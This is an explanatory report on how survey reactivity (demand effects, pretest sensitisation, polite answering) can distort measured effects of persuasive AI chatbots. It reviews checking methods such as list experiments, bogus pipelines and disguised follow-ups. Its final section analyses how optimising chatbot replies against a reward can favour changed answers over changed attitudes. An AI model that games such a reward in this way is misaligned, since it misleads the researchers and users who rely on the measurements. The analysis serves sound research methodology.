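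The evidence about motive also applies to chatbot studies. Most respondents who learned a hypothesis did little or nothing to support it, and there is no obvious reason why people would care more about pleasing the researchers in these studies. The evidence that respondents are too inattentive or confused to help doesn't apply, because a treated respondent can hardly be confused about what the chatbot was arguing for. Woodley and colleagues' attitude intervention may be the closest parallel, since the aim of such interventions is often easy to see. But if some participants had already recognised the aim, comparing them with people who were told it explicitly would understate the demand effect.

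In a rough calculation, Mummolo and Peterson take their 6-point estimate as a worst case. Because about 38% of respondents had guessed correctly, they estimate that demand would inflate an average effect by 2 or 3 points. They then subtract 3 points from 40 published estimates of other experiments' effects. Four estimates that were not statistically significant change sign, and two others lose significance. They conclude that demand is unlikely to matter much except in studies looking for very small effects.

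If everyone in a chatbot's treatment group knows the purpose, the same worst case gives an inflation of 6 points, not 2 or 3. The figure is speculative, because the estimate behind it may be due to chance and comes from experiments that work quite differently. But chatbot effects can be small enough for an inflation of that size to matter. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election. According to a referee's report that the journal published, the conversations moved stated candidate preference by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. For a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, the shift was roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group of voters.

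Comparing chatbots that argue for opposite sides doesn't solve the problem, because both groups know what their chatbot was for and obliging answers move them in opposite directions. If people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot move 2 points towards Trump to be obliging, and people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot move 2 points towards Harris for the same reason, demand effects add 4 points to the difference between the groups.

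One referee pointed out that people on a survey platform expect to complete a task, and that those willing to talk to a chatbot there may be unusually open to its arguments. The same referee noted that the study hadn't measured behaviour such as turnout or donations, and suggested checking whether participants would act on what they said. About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained after 41 days. A passing wish to be helpful doesn't explain that very well, although people may remember their earlier answers and stick to them.

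Researchers could test for demand directly by adding de Quidt and colleagues' messages after the conversation, but they would face an awkward choice between the weak and strong versions. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and both groups respond to the messages as strongly as people did in the economic games. The weak messages would open a gap of about 3 points in each group, and the strong ones a gap of 15. If the measured effect sits in the middle of the bounds, they would be:

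| Measured effect | Bounds from weak messages | Bounds from strong messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | About 0 to 6 | −12 to 18 |
| 10 points | About 7 to 13 | −5 to 25 |

The weak messages give bounds narrow enough to be useful, but the true effect could lie outside them, because one mild sentence may not outweigh ten minutes of argument for the other side. The bounds from the strong messages are more likely to contain the true effect, but they are so wide that even a 10-point shift could come entirely from respondents trying to help.

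## Does asking about an attitude change it?

Nadia rated the fuel tax at 40 before she talked to the chatbot and at 55 afterwards. Even if she didn't want to please anyone or care what others thought of her, her first answer could have affected her second, because it made her think about the tax, gave her a number to remember and committed her to a position. In the equation Y = A + R + E, some of these influences change A, some change R and some change both.

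### How a first answer affects the second

Campbell and Stanley pointed out that a pretest can make people more or less sensitive to the treatment, an effect called pretest sensitisation. If Nadia has just rated a fuel tax, she may listen more closely when the chatbot brings up fuel prices, so that good arguments change her attitude more. The pretest could also remind her why she dislikes the tax, and she may then argue back and change her attitude less. The pretest can also change her answer through a demand effect.

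People may also want to stay consistent with what they said before. If Nadia remembers answering 40, she may say 51 when her attitude has risen to 55, so as not to seem easily swayed. Suppose that her first answer was accurate, and that her second gives a weight w to her old attitude A₁ and the rest to her current attitude A₂. Then

Y₂ = wA₁ + (1 − w)A₂, so R = Y₂ − A₂ = −w(A₂ − A₁).

With w = 0.25, Nadia's answer is about 51 and R is about −4. A control respondent may want just as much to be consistent, but if his attitude hasn't moved, his R is zero. The reactivity is therefore treatment-dependent, and it shrinks the measured effect by a fraction w. In this example consistency distorts only Nadia's answer, but it can also affect her attitude if committing to 40 makes her look harder for flaws in the chatbot's case.

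### The Solomon four-group design

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to separate the effect of a pretest from the effect of a treatment. Researchers randomly assign people to treatment or control as usual, and also randomly choose half of each group to take the pretest. All four groups answer the final question. The fuel tax study might produce these averages:

| | Talked to the chatbot | Control | Effect of the chatbot |
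|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pretest | 59 | 51 | 8 |
| No pretest | 55 | 50 | 5 |

In the control column, the pretest on its own raised answers by 1 point. The interaction between pretest and treatment is the difference between the two effects:

(59 − 51) − (55 − 50) = 3.

An ordinary study that gave everyone a pretest would report an effect of 8 points, although the chatbot moves people who haven't taken one by only 5. Researchers usually get the same number from a regression,

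Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂P + b₃TP,

where T is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot and P is 1 for people who took the pretest. Here b₀ is 50, b₁ is 5, b₂ is 1 and b₃, the interaction, is 3. A value of b₃ clearly different from zero is evidence of sensitisation.

The interaction, b₃, is hard to estimate precisely because it combines the errors in all four averages. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s, its standard error is 2s/√n, twice the standard error of the chatbot's average effect. If s is 25 points and each group has 500 people, that is 2.2 points. The researchers would then miss a true interaction of 3 points about three times in four, even though it inflates the chatbot's effect by 60%.

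The design also can't detect reactivity to the final question, because everyone answers it. Researchers can't tell from the results whether the extra 3 points came from closer listening, which changes attitudes, or from a stronger demand effect.

### What Solomon studies have found

McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, reviewed ten Solomon studies of behaviour outside the laboratory. The clearest interaction came from a Norwegian study that trained school students to teach sex education to their peers. Among students who had first filled in an 80-item questionnaire, 70% of those who were trained and 51% of those who weren't had used a condom the last time they had sex. Among students who hadn't filled it in, 43% of those who were trained and 52% of those who weren't had done so. The training therefore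 seemed to raise condom use by 19 percentage points among students who had filled in the questionnaire and lower it by 9 points among those who hadn't, an interaction of 28 points. This result comes from a subgroup of 403 students, and dropout rates seem to have differed between the four groups. After a year the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

A study of cervical cancer screening among Cherokee women suggested the opposite. Health education raised attendance by 6 percentage points among women whom researchers had interviewed beforehand and by 13 points among those they had not, although this difference could be due to chance. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to say whether measuring people at the start of a trial biases its results. They also noted that earlier work had found larger effects of measurement on psychological outcomes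 than on behaviour, so any bias could be larger for attitudes.

An experiment on beliefs about medicinal cannabis is closer to the chatbot case. Landrum, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, showed US adults one of three messages. One message claimed that 97% of medical scientists agree that cannabis is an effective treatment for chronic pain, and a control message described continuing research on a compound in the plant. Only some participants had taken a pretest about cannabis a week earlier. Across the questions about attitudes and policies, the effect of the messages depended on whether people had taken this pretest (p = 0.030).

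Participants also estimated what share of scientists agreed. Compared with the control message, the 97% message raised this estimate by 11.9 points among people who had not taken a pretest but by only 5.8 among those who had. In the pretested groups, participants' own belief that cannabis works was weaker in the second survey than in the first, whichever message they read. Landrum and colleagues suggest that being asked twice made the subject seem more controversial than people had thought, which would mean that the questions changed people's attitudes as well as their answers.

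The evidence for sensitisation here is weaker than the halved effect suggests. The researchers recruited the no-pretest group separately, so the two samples may have differed from the start. They also left the estimates of scientific agreement out of the test that gave p = 0.030. When they asked people how far they agreed that a consensus exists, the 97% message had a slightly larger effect with the pretest (6.1 points) than without it (4.0).

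*Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* (Thompson, Luningham and colleagues, 2024) randomised whether participants took a pretest. The 632 participants used either an online tool for deciding about vaccination or a standard fact sheet. One of 19 tests for an interaction between the pretest and the tool was significant, which is about what chance would produce, although its p-value of 0.002 is rather low for a chance result. The tool lowered scores by 3.6 points on the main outcome, a 100-point scale of how conflicted people felt about the decision. The estimated interaction on that scale was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.8 to 7.8). The study found no sign of sensitisation on its main outcome, but it can't rule out an interaction as large as the tool's effect.

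### A more precise estimate or a less biased one

Researchers accept the risks of a pretest because it makes their estimates more precise. People's opinions vary widely before the treatment, and adjusting for each person's starting answer removes much of that variation from the comparison. If answers before and after the treatment have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by roughly 1 − r². At r = 0.8 this is 0.36, so 360 people with a pretest give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 without one.

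Political scientists long avoided pretests in survey experiments for fear of distorting the results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, 2021) compared designs in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, but with greater precision. Many researchers followed their advice to use repeated measures.

A much larger replication did find a bias. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments in three samples totalling 13,163 US adults, and randomly assigned people to answer once or twice. Three of the experiments used an ordinary pretest, giving nine comparisons across the samples. The effect was smaller with the pretest in all nine, by 10% to 56%, and three of the differences were statistically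 significant on their own. For example, among people on Prolific, learning that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget raised support for it by 11 points out of 100 without a pretest and by 7 with one. The nine effects averaged 12 points without a pretest and 9 with one.

Effects were smaller with the pretest. They should have been larger if people had mainly learned from the repeated question what the researchers hoped to see. The consistency formula predicts smaller effects, and a weight of w = 0.25 would reduce a 12-point effect to 9. But the same pattern would appear if the pretest put people on guard and they argued back, and in that case their attitudes really moved less. Jordan and colleagues also judge pretests suitable for very short surveys, where people should remember their first answer best and any pressure to repeat it should be strongest. This counts a little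 against consistency as the explanation.

They still recommend a pretest for most studies, since an estimate with a small bias and little noise is often closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. Suppose the chatbot moves people who haven't taken a pretest by 5 points, and a pretest shrinks this to 3.75, a bias of 1.25. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. With n people in each group, a standard deviation of 25 and r = 0.8, the two errors are

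with a pretest: 1.25² + 0.36 × 1,250/n

without a pretest: 1,250/n.

Studies with and without a pretest give equally accurate estimates when each group has about 510 people. The pretest improves the estimate in smaller studies and worsens it in larger ones. A university laboratory will often have fewer than 510 people per group, but a company that tests a chatbot on 100,000 people per group would get a better estimate without the pretest.

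Some studies give each person both treatments in random order and take a measurement after each. The first treatment may affect how people respond to the second, which researchers call carryover. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that averaging the two rounds estimates τ + δ/2, where τ is the true effect and δ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders, so the average estimates τ if average carryover is the same in both orders.

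Researchers often test for a gap and pool the rounds if they don't find one. Liu and Zhang showed that this is unsafe by taking real data from an experiment on welfare spending and changing one group's second answers by 0.20 points on a three-point scale. The usual test didn't detect the change, even though it shifted the pooled estimate by 0.10, or about three standard errors. They still endorse the design because they found that many published conclusions would survive plausible amounts of carryover. But they want researchers to argue in advance that carryover will be equal instead of relying on the test.

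### Stating a view can create one

People who first form an opinion about a fuel tax because a survey asks for one may recall that opinion the next time the subject comes up, instead of thinking it through again. In 1988, Jack Feldman and John Lynch called this self-generated validity. Answers to one question can then predict later answers, and even behaviour, partly because the question created the opinion behind them. Asking can therefore change the attitude as well as the answer. It also weakens tests of whether a change in attitude lasts, because the earlier question may have helped it last.

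People can come to believe what they say, even when they say it to suit their listener. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. In a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes, students read an ambiguous description of a man and then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to match. Later, their own memories and opinions of the man leaned the same way, but this didn't happen among students who had expected to write a description and never wrote one. If giving a polite answer has the same effect, what began as R becomes part of A.

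If questions create or strengthen attitudes, they might also change what people do. Researchers call this the question-behaviour effect. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 trials, with about 104,000 people in total, that compared people who answered questions with people who did not. Answering raised health-related behaviour by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). An effect of this size would raise attendance at a screening appointment from 50% to about 53%. The estimate was 0.07 in trials whose questions covered attitudes and 0.05 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

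The effect was also 0.06 whether researchers measured behaviour objectively or relied on people's own reports, so if questions have any effect, they seem to change behaviour and not just how people report it. The true average could easily be smaller than 0.06. The six trials with preregistered protocols give an estimate of −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 for the other 37, and Miles and colleagues found signs that trials without an effect had gone unpublished.

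*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behavior*, a meta-analysis of 116 published tests, reports a larger effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Participants in those tests said what they intended or expected to do, which may commit people more than giving an opinion does. The analysis found little support for the idea that questions work by making attitudes easier to bring to mind, or for three other popular explanations. A change in behaviour after a survey is therefore weak evidence that the survey changed anyone's attitude.

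### Answering the same questions again and again

Panel conditioning occurs when taking part in earlier rounds of a survey changes how people answer later ones. It can change their attitudes, in the ways already described, or how they approach the questions. In one week-long study that Stone and colleagues describe, the share of implausibly fast responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 short surveys. They also report that people often rate bad moods higher the first few times they answer than they do later, with no apparent reason for their moods to have improved. An app that asks users about their stress every day could therefore seem to reduce it while doing nothing, but a control group that answers equally often would show the same fall in reported stress.

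Response shift is a change in how people use the scale. Someone who has been through childbirth may give a lower number to a pain she would once have rated near the top, because she now has something worse to compare it with. A viewer who has spent a month watching excellent videos may give three stars to one that would have earned four before, even though she enjoys it just as much. She may also give it three stars because the better videos have made her enjoy it less, which is a change in attitude, and the two cases can't be told apart from the rating alone. In an experiment where only the treatment group saw the excellent videos, response shift would lower only that group's ratings, so a real improvement in the platform could look smaller than it was.

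People's interpretation of a question can also change. In studies of an anxiety questionnaire, people who answered more of the items began to apply a higher standard before calling themselves anxious.

One long political survey offers some reassurance. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* (Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner, 2025) analysed about 2,800 Austrians, some of whom had completed as many as 23 rounds. Immigration questions had appeared in 18 of the rounds, but people who had taken part more often didn't give more extreme answers to them. They were also no more likely to rush or to tick the same box throughout, and were slightly less likely to fail an attention check, by 0.3 percentage points per round. However, careful respondents may have chosen to stay in the panel longer. The panel also had no separate sample of newcomers for comparison, so the study couldn't show whether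 years of questions had moved average opinion.

### When measuring becomes part of the treatment

When an AI system keeps asking its users what they think, the effect of the questions matters differently depending on who is asked. If a company surveys every user in the same way for as long as they use the product, users actually get the combined effect of the chatbot and the questions. If it surveys a few users and applies what it learns to everyone, as video platforms do, it may be optimising for people whom the survey has changed.

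A pretest that shrinks every effect by a quarter wouldn't change which chatbot such a company chooses, but one that helps some chatbots more than others can:

| | Effect on surveyed users | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 8 | 4 |
| Chatbot B | 7 | 6 |

The company would pick A, although most of its users would have been more persuaded by B. A might have done better because it referred to the rating a user had just given, which it couldn't do with someone who never gave one.

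If a company surveys the same people repeatedly, a polite answer to one survey can affect the attitude that the next one measures. Suppose a user's opinion of a chatbot is 60 out of 100, but to be nice she always rates it 6 points above her real opinion, which then moves a quarter of the way towards her answer. Her opinion rises by 1.5 points with each survey and reaches 75 after ten, although the chatbot hasn't improved. Her higher opinion would by then be sincere, and it might last and affect what she does. Trials of the question-behaviour effect don't suggest that real opinions drift this fast, but most of them didn't survey people repeatedly. The company could discover that its surveys had raised users' opinions only by leaving some randomly chosen users unsurveyed and comparing how the two groups behaved.

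## How can answers be checked when respondents may be adjusting them?

A company that leaves some users unsurveyed can learn whether its questions change behaviour, but not whether the people who answered were just being polite. Demand messages show how far answers shift when respondents are told what the researcher expects, and a Solomon design shows how a pretest affects later results. Neither provides a second measure of the attitude to compare with the first. Several other methods do, but each removes only some of the reasons people have for adjusting an answer.

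### List experiments and randomised response

In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Half of them, chosen at random, see a short list of harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added, for instance "I support the fuel tax". Suppose the short list gets an average count of 2.10 and the long list 2.45. The harmless statements should contribute 2.10 to both averages, so the rest comes from the tax:

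2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35, or 35% support.

If 45% of similar people say they support the tax when asked directly, the 10-point gap suggests that some say so only because someone can see their answer.

The method assumes that people count the sensitive statement truthfully and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calls these assumptions "no liars" and "no design effects". The list also has to hide each person's answer to the sensitive statement. Someone who answers "five" to the long list reveals that all five statements are true of her, including the sensitive one, so researchers try to include some statements that few people would count.

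Hiding the answer helps respondents who are embarrassed by it, but not those who want the study to succeed. Nadia can still add one to her count as a favour to the researchers, because this raises the average even if they don't know she did it. Blair and colleagues also point out that a list doesn't hide the answer from the respondent herself, so it can't correct answers that protect her self-image. Even if the list and the direct question agree, both may contain a demand effect.

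Randomised response gives cover in a different way. Each respondent privately rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6, and answers truthfully on any other number. If a share π supports the tax, then

P(yes) = 1/6 + (4/6)π.

When 40% say yes, π is (0.40 − 0.167)/0.667, which is again 35%. No single "yes" reveals anything for certain. The method depends on people following the die even when it makes them say something untrue about themselves, and some won't. It also doesn't stop an obliging respondent from saying "yes" whatever she rolls.

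Researchers can seldom check either method against the truth. One exception is a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi, where Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro compared survey estimates with the official count. Direct questions understated the vote against the measure. The indirect methods came closer, and randomised response came closest.

Blair and colleagues collected 264 comparisons of list experiments with direct questions from 92 papers. In studies where researchers expected people to overstate their support for an authoritarian government, direct questions gave figures 14 points higher than lists did. For vote buying, direct questions gave figures about 8 points lower. On racial prejudice there was no clear difference, and if anything people admitted to slightly more of it when asked directly. Respondents may be candid about prejudice, or the list may not make them feel safe enough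 to admit it, but the comparisons don't show which explanation is right.

A fuel tax is a less sensitive subject than a dictator's popularity, so social desirability bias in Nadia's answer may be small. The demand effect is the bigger concern, and list experiments handle it badly.

### Why small persuasion effects are hard to confirm

List experiments are also much less precise than direct questions. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The estimate is noisier because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement and because people differ in how many of the harmless statements they count. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

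In the fuel tax example, if 2,000 people answer in each format, the list estimate of 35% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap between the two formats could be from about 2 to 18 points. A direct question often estimates support more accurately, even when it is biased. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list is more accurate overall only when the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points in a sample of 1,000, or 3.9 points in a sample of 2,000.

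List experiments are less precise in persuasion studies, which require one estimate for people who talked to the chatbot and another for the control group. If 2,000 people take part in total, each estimate is based on 1,000 of them and has a standard error of 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error √2 times larger again, or 8.2 points, so the study would probably not detect a true effect of 3 points.

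The table shows how many people a study would need, split evenly between treatment and control, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. It assumes about half of them support the policy.

| True effect on the share who support the tax | Direct question | Randomised response | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8,700 | 19,600 | 117,000 |
| 10 points | 780 | 1,800 | 10,500 |

Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one of them, roughly halves the variance and therefore the number of people required. Detecting an effect of 3 points still takes more than 58,000 people. Detecting treatment-dependent reactivity takes even more, because the study must show that the chatbot's effect is smaller on the list than on the direct question. A list experiment that finds "no significant difference" between the two effects is therefore weak evidence against such reactivity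 unless its sample is very large.

### The bogus pipeline

Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, suggested persuading people that a machine could read their attitudes. The researcher attaches electrodes to the participant and stages a demonstration in which the machine seems to work, for example by "detecting" opinions the researcher already secretly knows. The participant then predicts what the machine will show about a new topic. Jones and Sigall assumed that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine", so people would predict honestly.

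In an early application by Sigall and Page, white participants attributed more negative traits to Black people when attached to the machine than when they weren't. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found a reliable average effect consistent with people giving fewer socially desirable answers. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's reading.

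The answers were not necessarily truer. Ostrom (1973), in *The bogus pipeline*, doubted that the technique was better than an ordinary rating scale, except perhaps in sensitivity. Jones and Sigall weren't sure why it worked. Participants might fear being caught lying, or the machine might direct their attention to their feelings and away from their considered views.

Plant, Devine and Brazy (2003) developed the second possibility in *The Bogus Pipeline and Motivations to Respond Without Prejudice*. They compared public answers, private answers and predictions of the machine's reading among 189 psychology students. Some students rejected prejudice on principle but also worried about what others would think. Earlier work suggested that such people often notice biased reactions in themselves that they disapprove of. Plant and colleagues expected these students to endorse few stereotypes in private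 but more when attached to the machine, because the students would expect it to detect those reactions. The researchers interpret their results as fitting this account, with private answers reflecting what people believe and pipeline answers reflecting the bias they know they have.

Schwitzgebel's Juliet, who sincerely believes in racial equality but doesn't always react accordingly, would give two different answers without lying in either. If attitudes are broad patterns of this kind, the machine draws out a different part of the pattern, and there is no reason to call that part her real attitude.

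The pipeline would probably discourage Nadia from adding a few points out of politeness. It would have no effect if she had temporarily talked herself into liking the tax, because she would expect the machine to confirm her answer. The machine may also create a demand effect, since people who hear that it can detect hidden prejudice may conclude that the researchers expect to find some. The procedure depends on deception, and *Misinformation in Experimental Political Science* (2022) notes that the American Political Science Association has cautioned against giving participants false information about the world. It also requires electrodes, which are difficult to attach to people taking a survey online.

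### Paying for accurate answers

Researchers can give people a financial reason to say what they believe, provided that the belief is about something they can later check. Suppose they ask Nadia how likely it is that fuel sales will fall in the year after the tax comes in. She answers with a probability q, and they pay her, in pounds,

1 − (x − q)²,

where x is 1 if sales fall and 0 if they don't. Her expected payment is highest when q is what she really thinks. If she believes the chance is 60% and says so, she can expect 76p. If she says 80% to please the researchers, she can expect 72p.

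Exaggerating by 20 points costs her only 4p, which might not be enough to stop her. The researchers could put more money at stake, but then she may think longer about the question or look up the answer, and so no longer be typical of people who have only talked to a chatbot.

John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting "don't know", sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. Some of the gap had apparently come from people giving answers that supported their party rather than answers they believed. In contrast, Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, found that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election seemed to believe it. They tested this by offering people two chances to bet on predictions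 that followed from the claim, and by using a list experiment and two kinds of appeal for honesty.

Several methods agreed, which makes Graham and Yair's result more convincing than any one method would, since someone who answers a list experiment dishonestly has no obvious reason to lose money on a bet. But they studied a belief about what had happened, whereas Nadia's support for the tax is an evaluation that no later event will prove correct. Researchers can pay her for accurate predictions of the tax's effects, which may show whether she believed the chatbot's factual claims, but she could believe all of them and still dislike the tax.

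### Implicit measures

With implicit measures, researchers infer an attitude from how people perform a task, usually a fast one. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. If someone sorts faster when words about a tax share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words, that person is supposed to have a more favourable association with the tax.

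People can adjust their responses even on a fast task. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which Germans successfully faked a pro-Turkish result when told to. Early studies suggested that faking was hard, but later ones found that people can do it if the instructions are specific enough.

For persuasion, it matters more whether anything else changes when an implicit measure does. Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies (87,418 participants) that tried to shift implicit measures. Many succeeded, but the average effects were below 0.30 standard deviations, and signs of publication bias suggest that the true effects are smaller. Effects on questionnaire answers were smaller still, and most effects on behaviour were trivial.

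In the meta-analysis, the researchers then tested whether the procedures changed behaviour by changing the implicit measure. They found no sign of this across the 63 samples with suitable data. The clearest changes in behaviour came from six procedures that made people feel threatened, which shifted behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but the implicit measures by only 0.05.

Implicit tasks are unreliable, which makes any path that runs through them look weaker than it is, so noise could have hidden a real connection. About 82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students, and fewer than 7% followed people over time. The results therefore don't prove that automatic associations have no influence on what people do, but they are enough to rule out using a shift on an implicit task as evidence that a chatbot has changed someone's attitude in a way that would matter outside the task.

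A failure to shift isn't good evidence of faking either. The average correlation between implicit and explicit measures in these studies was only 0.14, so the two often disagree even when nobody is pretending.

### Follow-ups that respondents don't connect with the treatment

Researchers can also keep the ordinary survey question and remove the reason to adjust the answer. If Nadia doesn't know that a survey is connected to the chatbot, she can't use her answers to please the chatbot's developers. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), the model for this approach, tested whether a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes could reduce prejudice against transgender people in Miami.

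Before any canvassing, the researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters and invited them to take part in what looked like a general series of university opinion surveys. They randomly assigned the 1,825 who completed the first survey to a visit from canvassers, either about transgender people (913) or about recycling (912). In the visits about transgender people, canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences.

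In all, 501 people came to the door. The recycling visits let the researchers compare two groups of people who had opened the door, one for each conversation. Without those visits, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the conversation with differences between people who answer the door to strangers and people who don't.

Everyone who had come to the door received more surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, continuing the series they had already joined. Each survey contained dozens of unrelated questions and only a few about transgender people. The researchers looked for signs that respondents had connected the surveys with the visit and found none.

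The conversations raised people's warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group. Broockman and Kalla compare this with the 8.5-point average increase in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The treated group remained more accepting in all four surveys, and 385 people answered the last.

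The treatment had no effect on support for a law against discrimination after three days or three weeks. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. At six weeks, the treated group was 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from −3 to 3. The difference was 0.40 immediately after everyone had watched a hostile campaign advertisement, and 0.30 at three months. The three-month difference was statistically significant in a one-tailed test but narrowly missed significance in the usual two-tailed test.

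People were unlikely to be trying to please the canvassers when they answered an apparently unrelated survey three months later. Social desirability bias is harder to rule out, because the visit may have taught them that hostility to transgender people is unacceptable, which could affect their answers to any survey. Answering the earlier surveys may also have helped the effect last, and the study had no comparison group that skipped them.

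This design is also expensive. The researchers sent about 180 invitations for each person who completed the final survey. A chatbot study could copy the design by first recruiting people to a general opinion panel, then inviting some of them through a separate channel to talk to a chatbot. The comparison group would talk to a chatbot about recycling. It is hard to keep the survey and the chatbot separate on a platform where both invitations arrive in the same inbox. If researchers survey the same respondents a month later under the same study name, the respondents can still connect the survey to the chatbot.

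### Behaviour inside and outside the study

Observing what people do, instead of asking them, does not necessarily avoid these problems. A participant who signs a petition in front of a researcher, or gives part of her study payment to a campaign, knows that someone will see it, and she may do it for the same reason that she would have adjusted a rating on a slider. Jones and Sigall observe that someone might agree to circulate a petition because serving a worthy cause makes them feel good about themselves, whatever they think of the person who asked. In the economic games that de Quidt and colleagues used, strong messages about what the researchers wanted changed how people divided real money.

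In many studies, participants agree to volunteer or to put up a sign, but the researchers never find out whether they do. Jones and Sigall call such measures "behavioroid", a term they take from Aronson and Carlsmith, and raise the suspicion that participants don't expect to have to follow through. They think people care less about how they look to others as the consequences become more serious. Giving away £50 of one's own money is therefore better evidence of an attitude than giving away £3 of a bonus just received. Researchers have also counted petition signatures and donations after conversations with AI persuaders, but those results may depend on who the participants thought was watching.

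Unobtrusive measures avoid this problem by using behaviour that people never produced for researchers. Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell and two colleagues collected examples in their 1966 book *Unobtrusive Measures*. In the most famous one, the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks at a Chicago museum wore out every six weeks or so, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years, which revealed the exhibit's popularity without anyone questioning visitors. Archives serve the same purpose. In a survey after the 1952 US election, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Some of that gap may come from who agrees to take surveys. Blair and colleagues think faulty memory accounts for more of the usual overstatement than embarrassment does.

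Traces can mislead because many things besides an attitude can produce them. The floor tiles around a museum exhibit wear out faster if children shuffle, or if the exhibit is on the way to the toilets. Voting records show who voted but not for whom, so a study of persuasion would have to apply its treatment to whole districts and compare their vote totals. Webb and his colleagues recommended combining measures that have different faults, because a conclusion that all of them support is less likely to result from a fault in any one.

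Traces also dilute the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose that support for the tax is 50% in the control group and 56% among people who talked to the chatbot, and that one supporter in ten signs a public petition in the following month. Then 5% of the control group and 5.6% of the chatbot group sign. A study would need about 22,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If a smaller study found no difference in signatures, that would be little evidence about whether the 6-point difference in support was real.

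### Matching methods to kinds of reactivity

Each method is useful against particular reasons for adjusting an answer. "Reveal" in the table means that a difference between the answers obtained with this method and the answers to an ordinary question would be evidence of that kind of reactivity.

| Method | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| List experiment | Answers that people give only because someone can see them | Counts that people raise to help the researchers or protect their self-image; small differences between treatment and control |
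| Randomised response | The same, with fewer respondents | "Yes" answers from people who ignore the die; answers that protect self-image |
| Bogus pipeline | Deliberate faking, if people believe in the machine | Temporary but sincere enthusiasm; guesses about what the machine ought to find |
| Payment for accuracy | Politeness or cheerleading about checkable facts | Misreporting of an evaluation, such as support for a tax |
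| Implicit measures | Possibly, careful self-presentation in a questionnaire | Faking on the task itself; whether behaviour will change |
| Disguised, delayed follow-up | Answers meant to please whoever delivered the treatment; enthusiasm that soon fades | A lasting change in which answers seem respectable; effects of the surveys themselves |
| Behaviour inside the study | Answers that people won't back with money or effort | Signatures and gifts meant for whoever is watching |
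| Unobtrusive traces | Changes in answers that don't carry over to life outside the study, given a large sample | Why the answers and the behaviour differ |

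## When does optimisation favour changed answers over changed attitudes?

A disguised follow-up can help researchers estimate how much of one chatbot's measured effect is reactivity. But optimisation compares many possible replies, so politeness that Nadia shows equally to all of them doesn't change which one scores highest. Whether optimisation favours changed answers over changed attitudes depends on how much the replies' reactive effects differ, compared with how much their real effects differ.

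### Choosing the best of several replies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the real and reactive effects of a chatbot's candidate replies are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 points and 1 point respectively. The two effects are independent, so a reply with a large real effect is no more likely than any other to have a large reactive effect. The measured effect is their sum, so its variance is 2² + 1² = 5 and its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24 points.

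On average, the highest of 12 values from a normal distribution lies 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 lies 2.51 above it. If the reward model predicts measured effects perfectly, picking the best of 12 gains 1.63 × 2.24 = 3.6 points over an average reply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that in a case like this the gain divides in proportion to the variances. If A and R are a reply's real and reactive effects,

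real share = Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(R)) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%.

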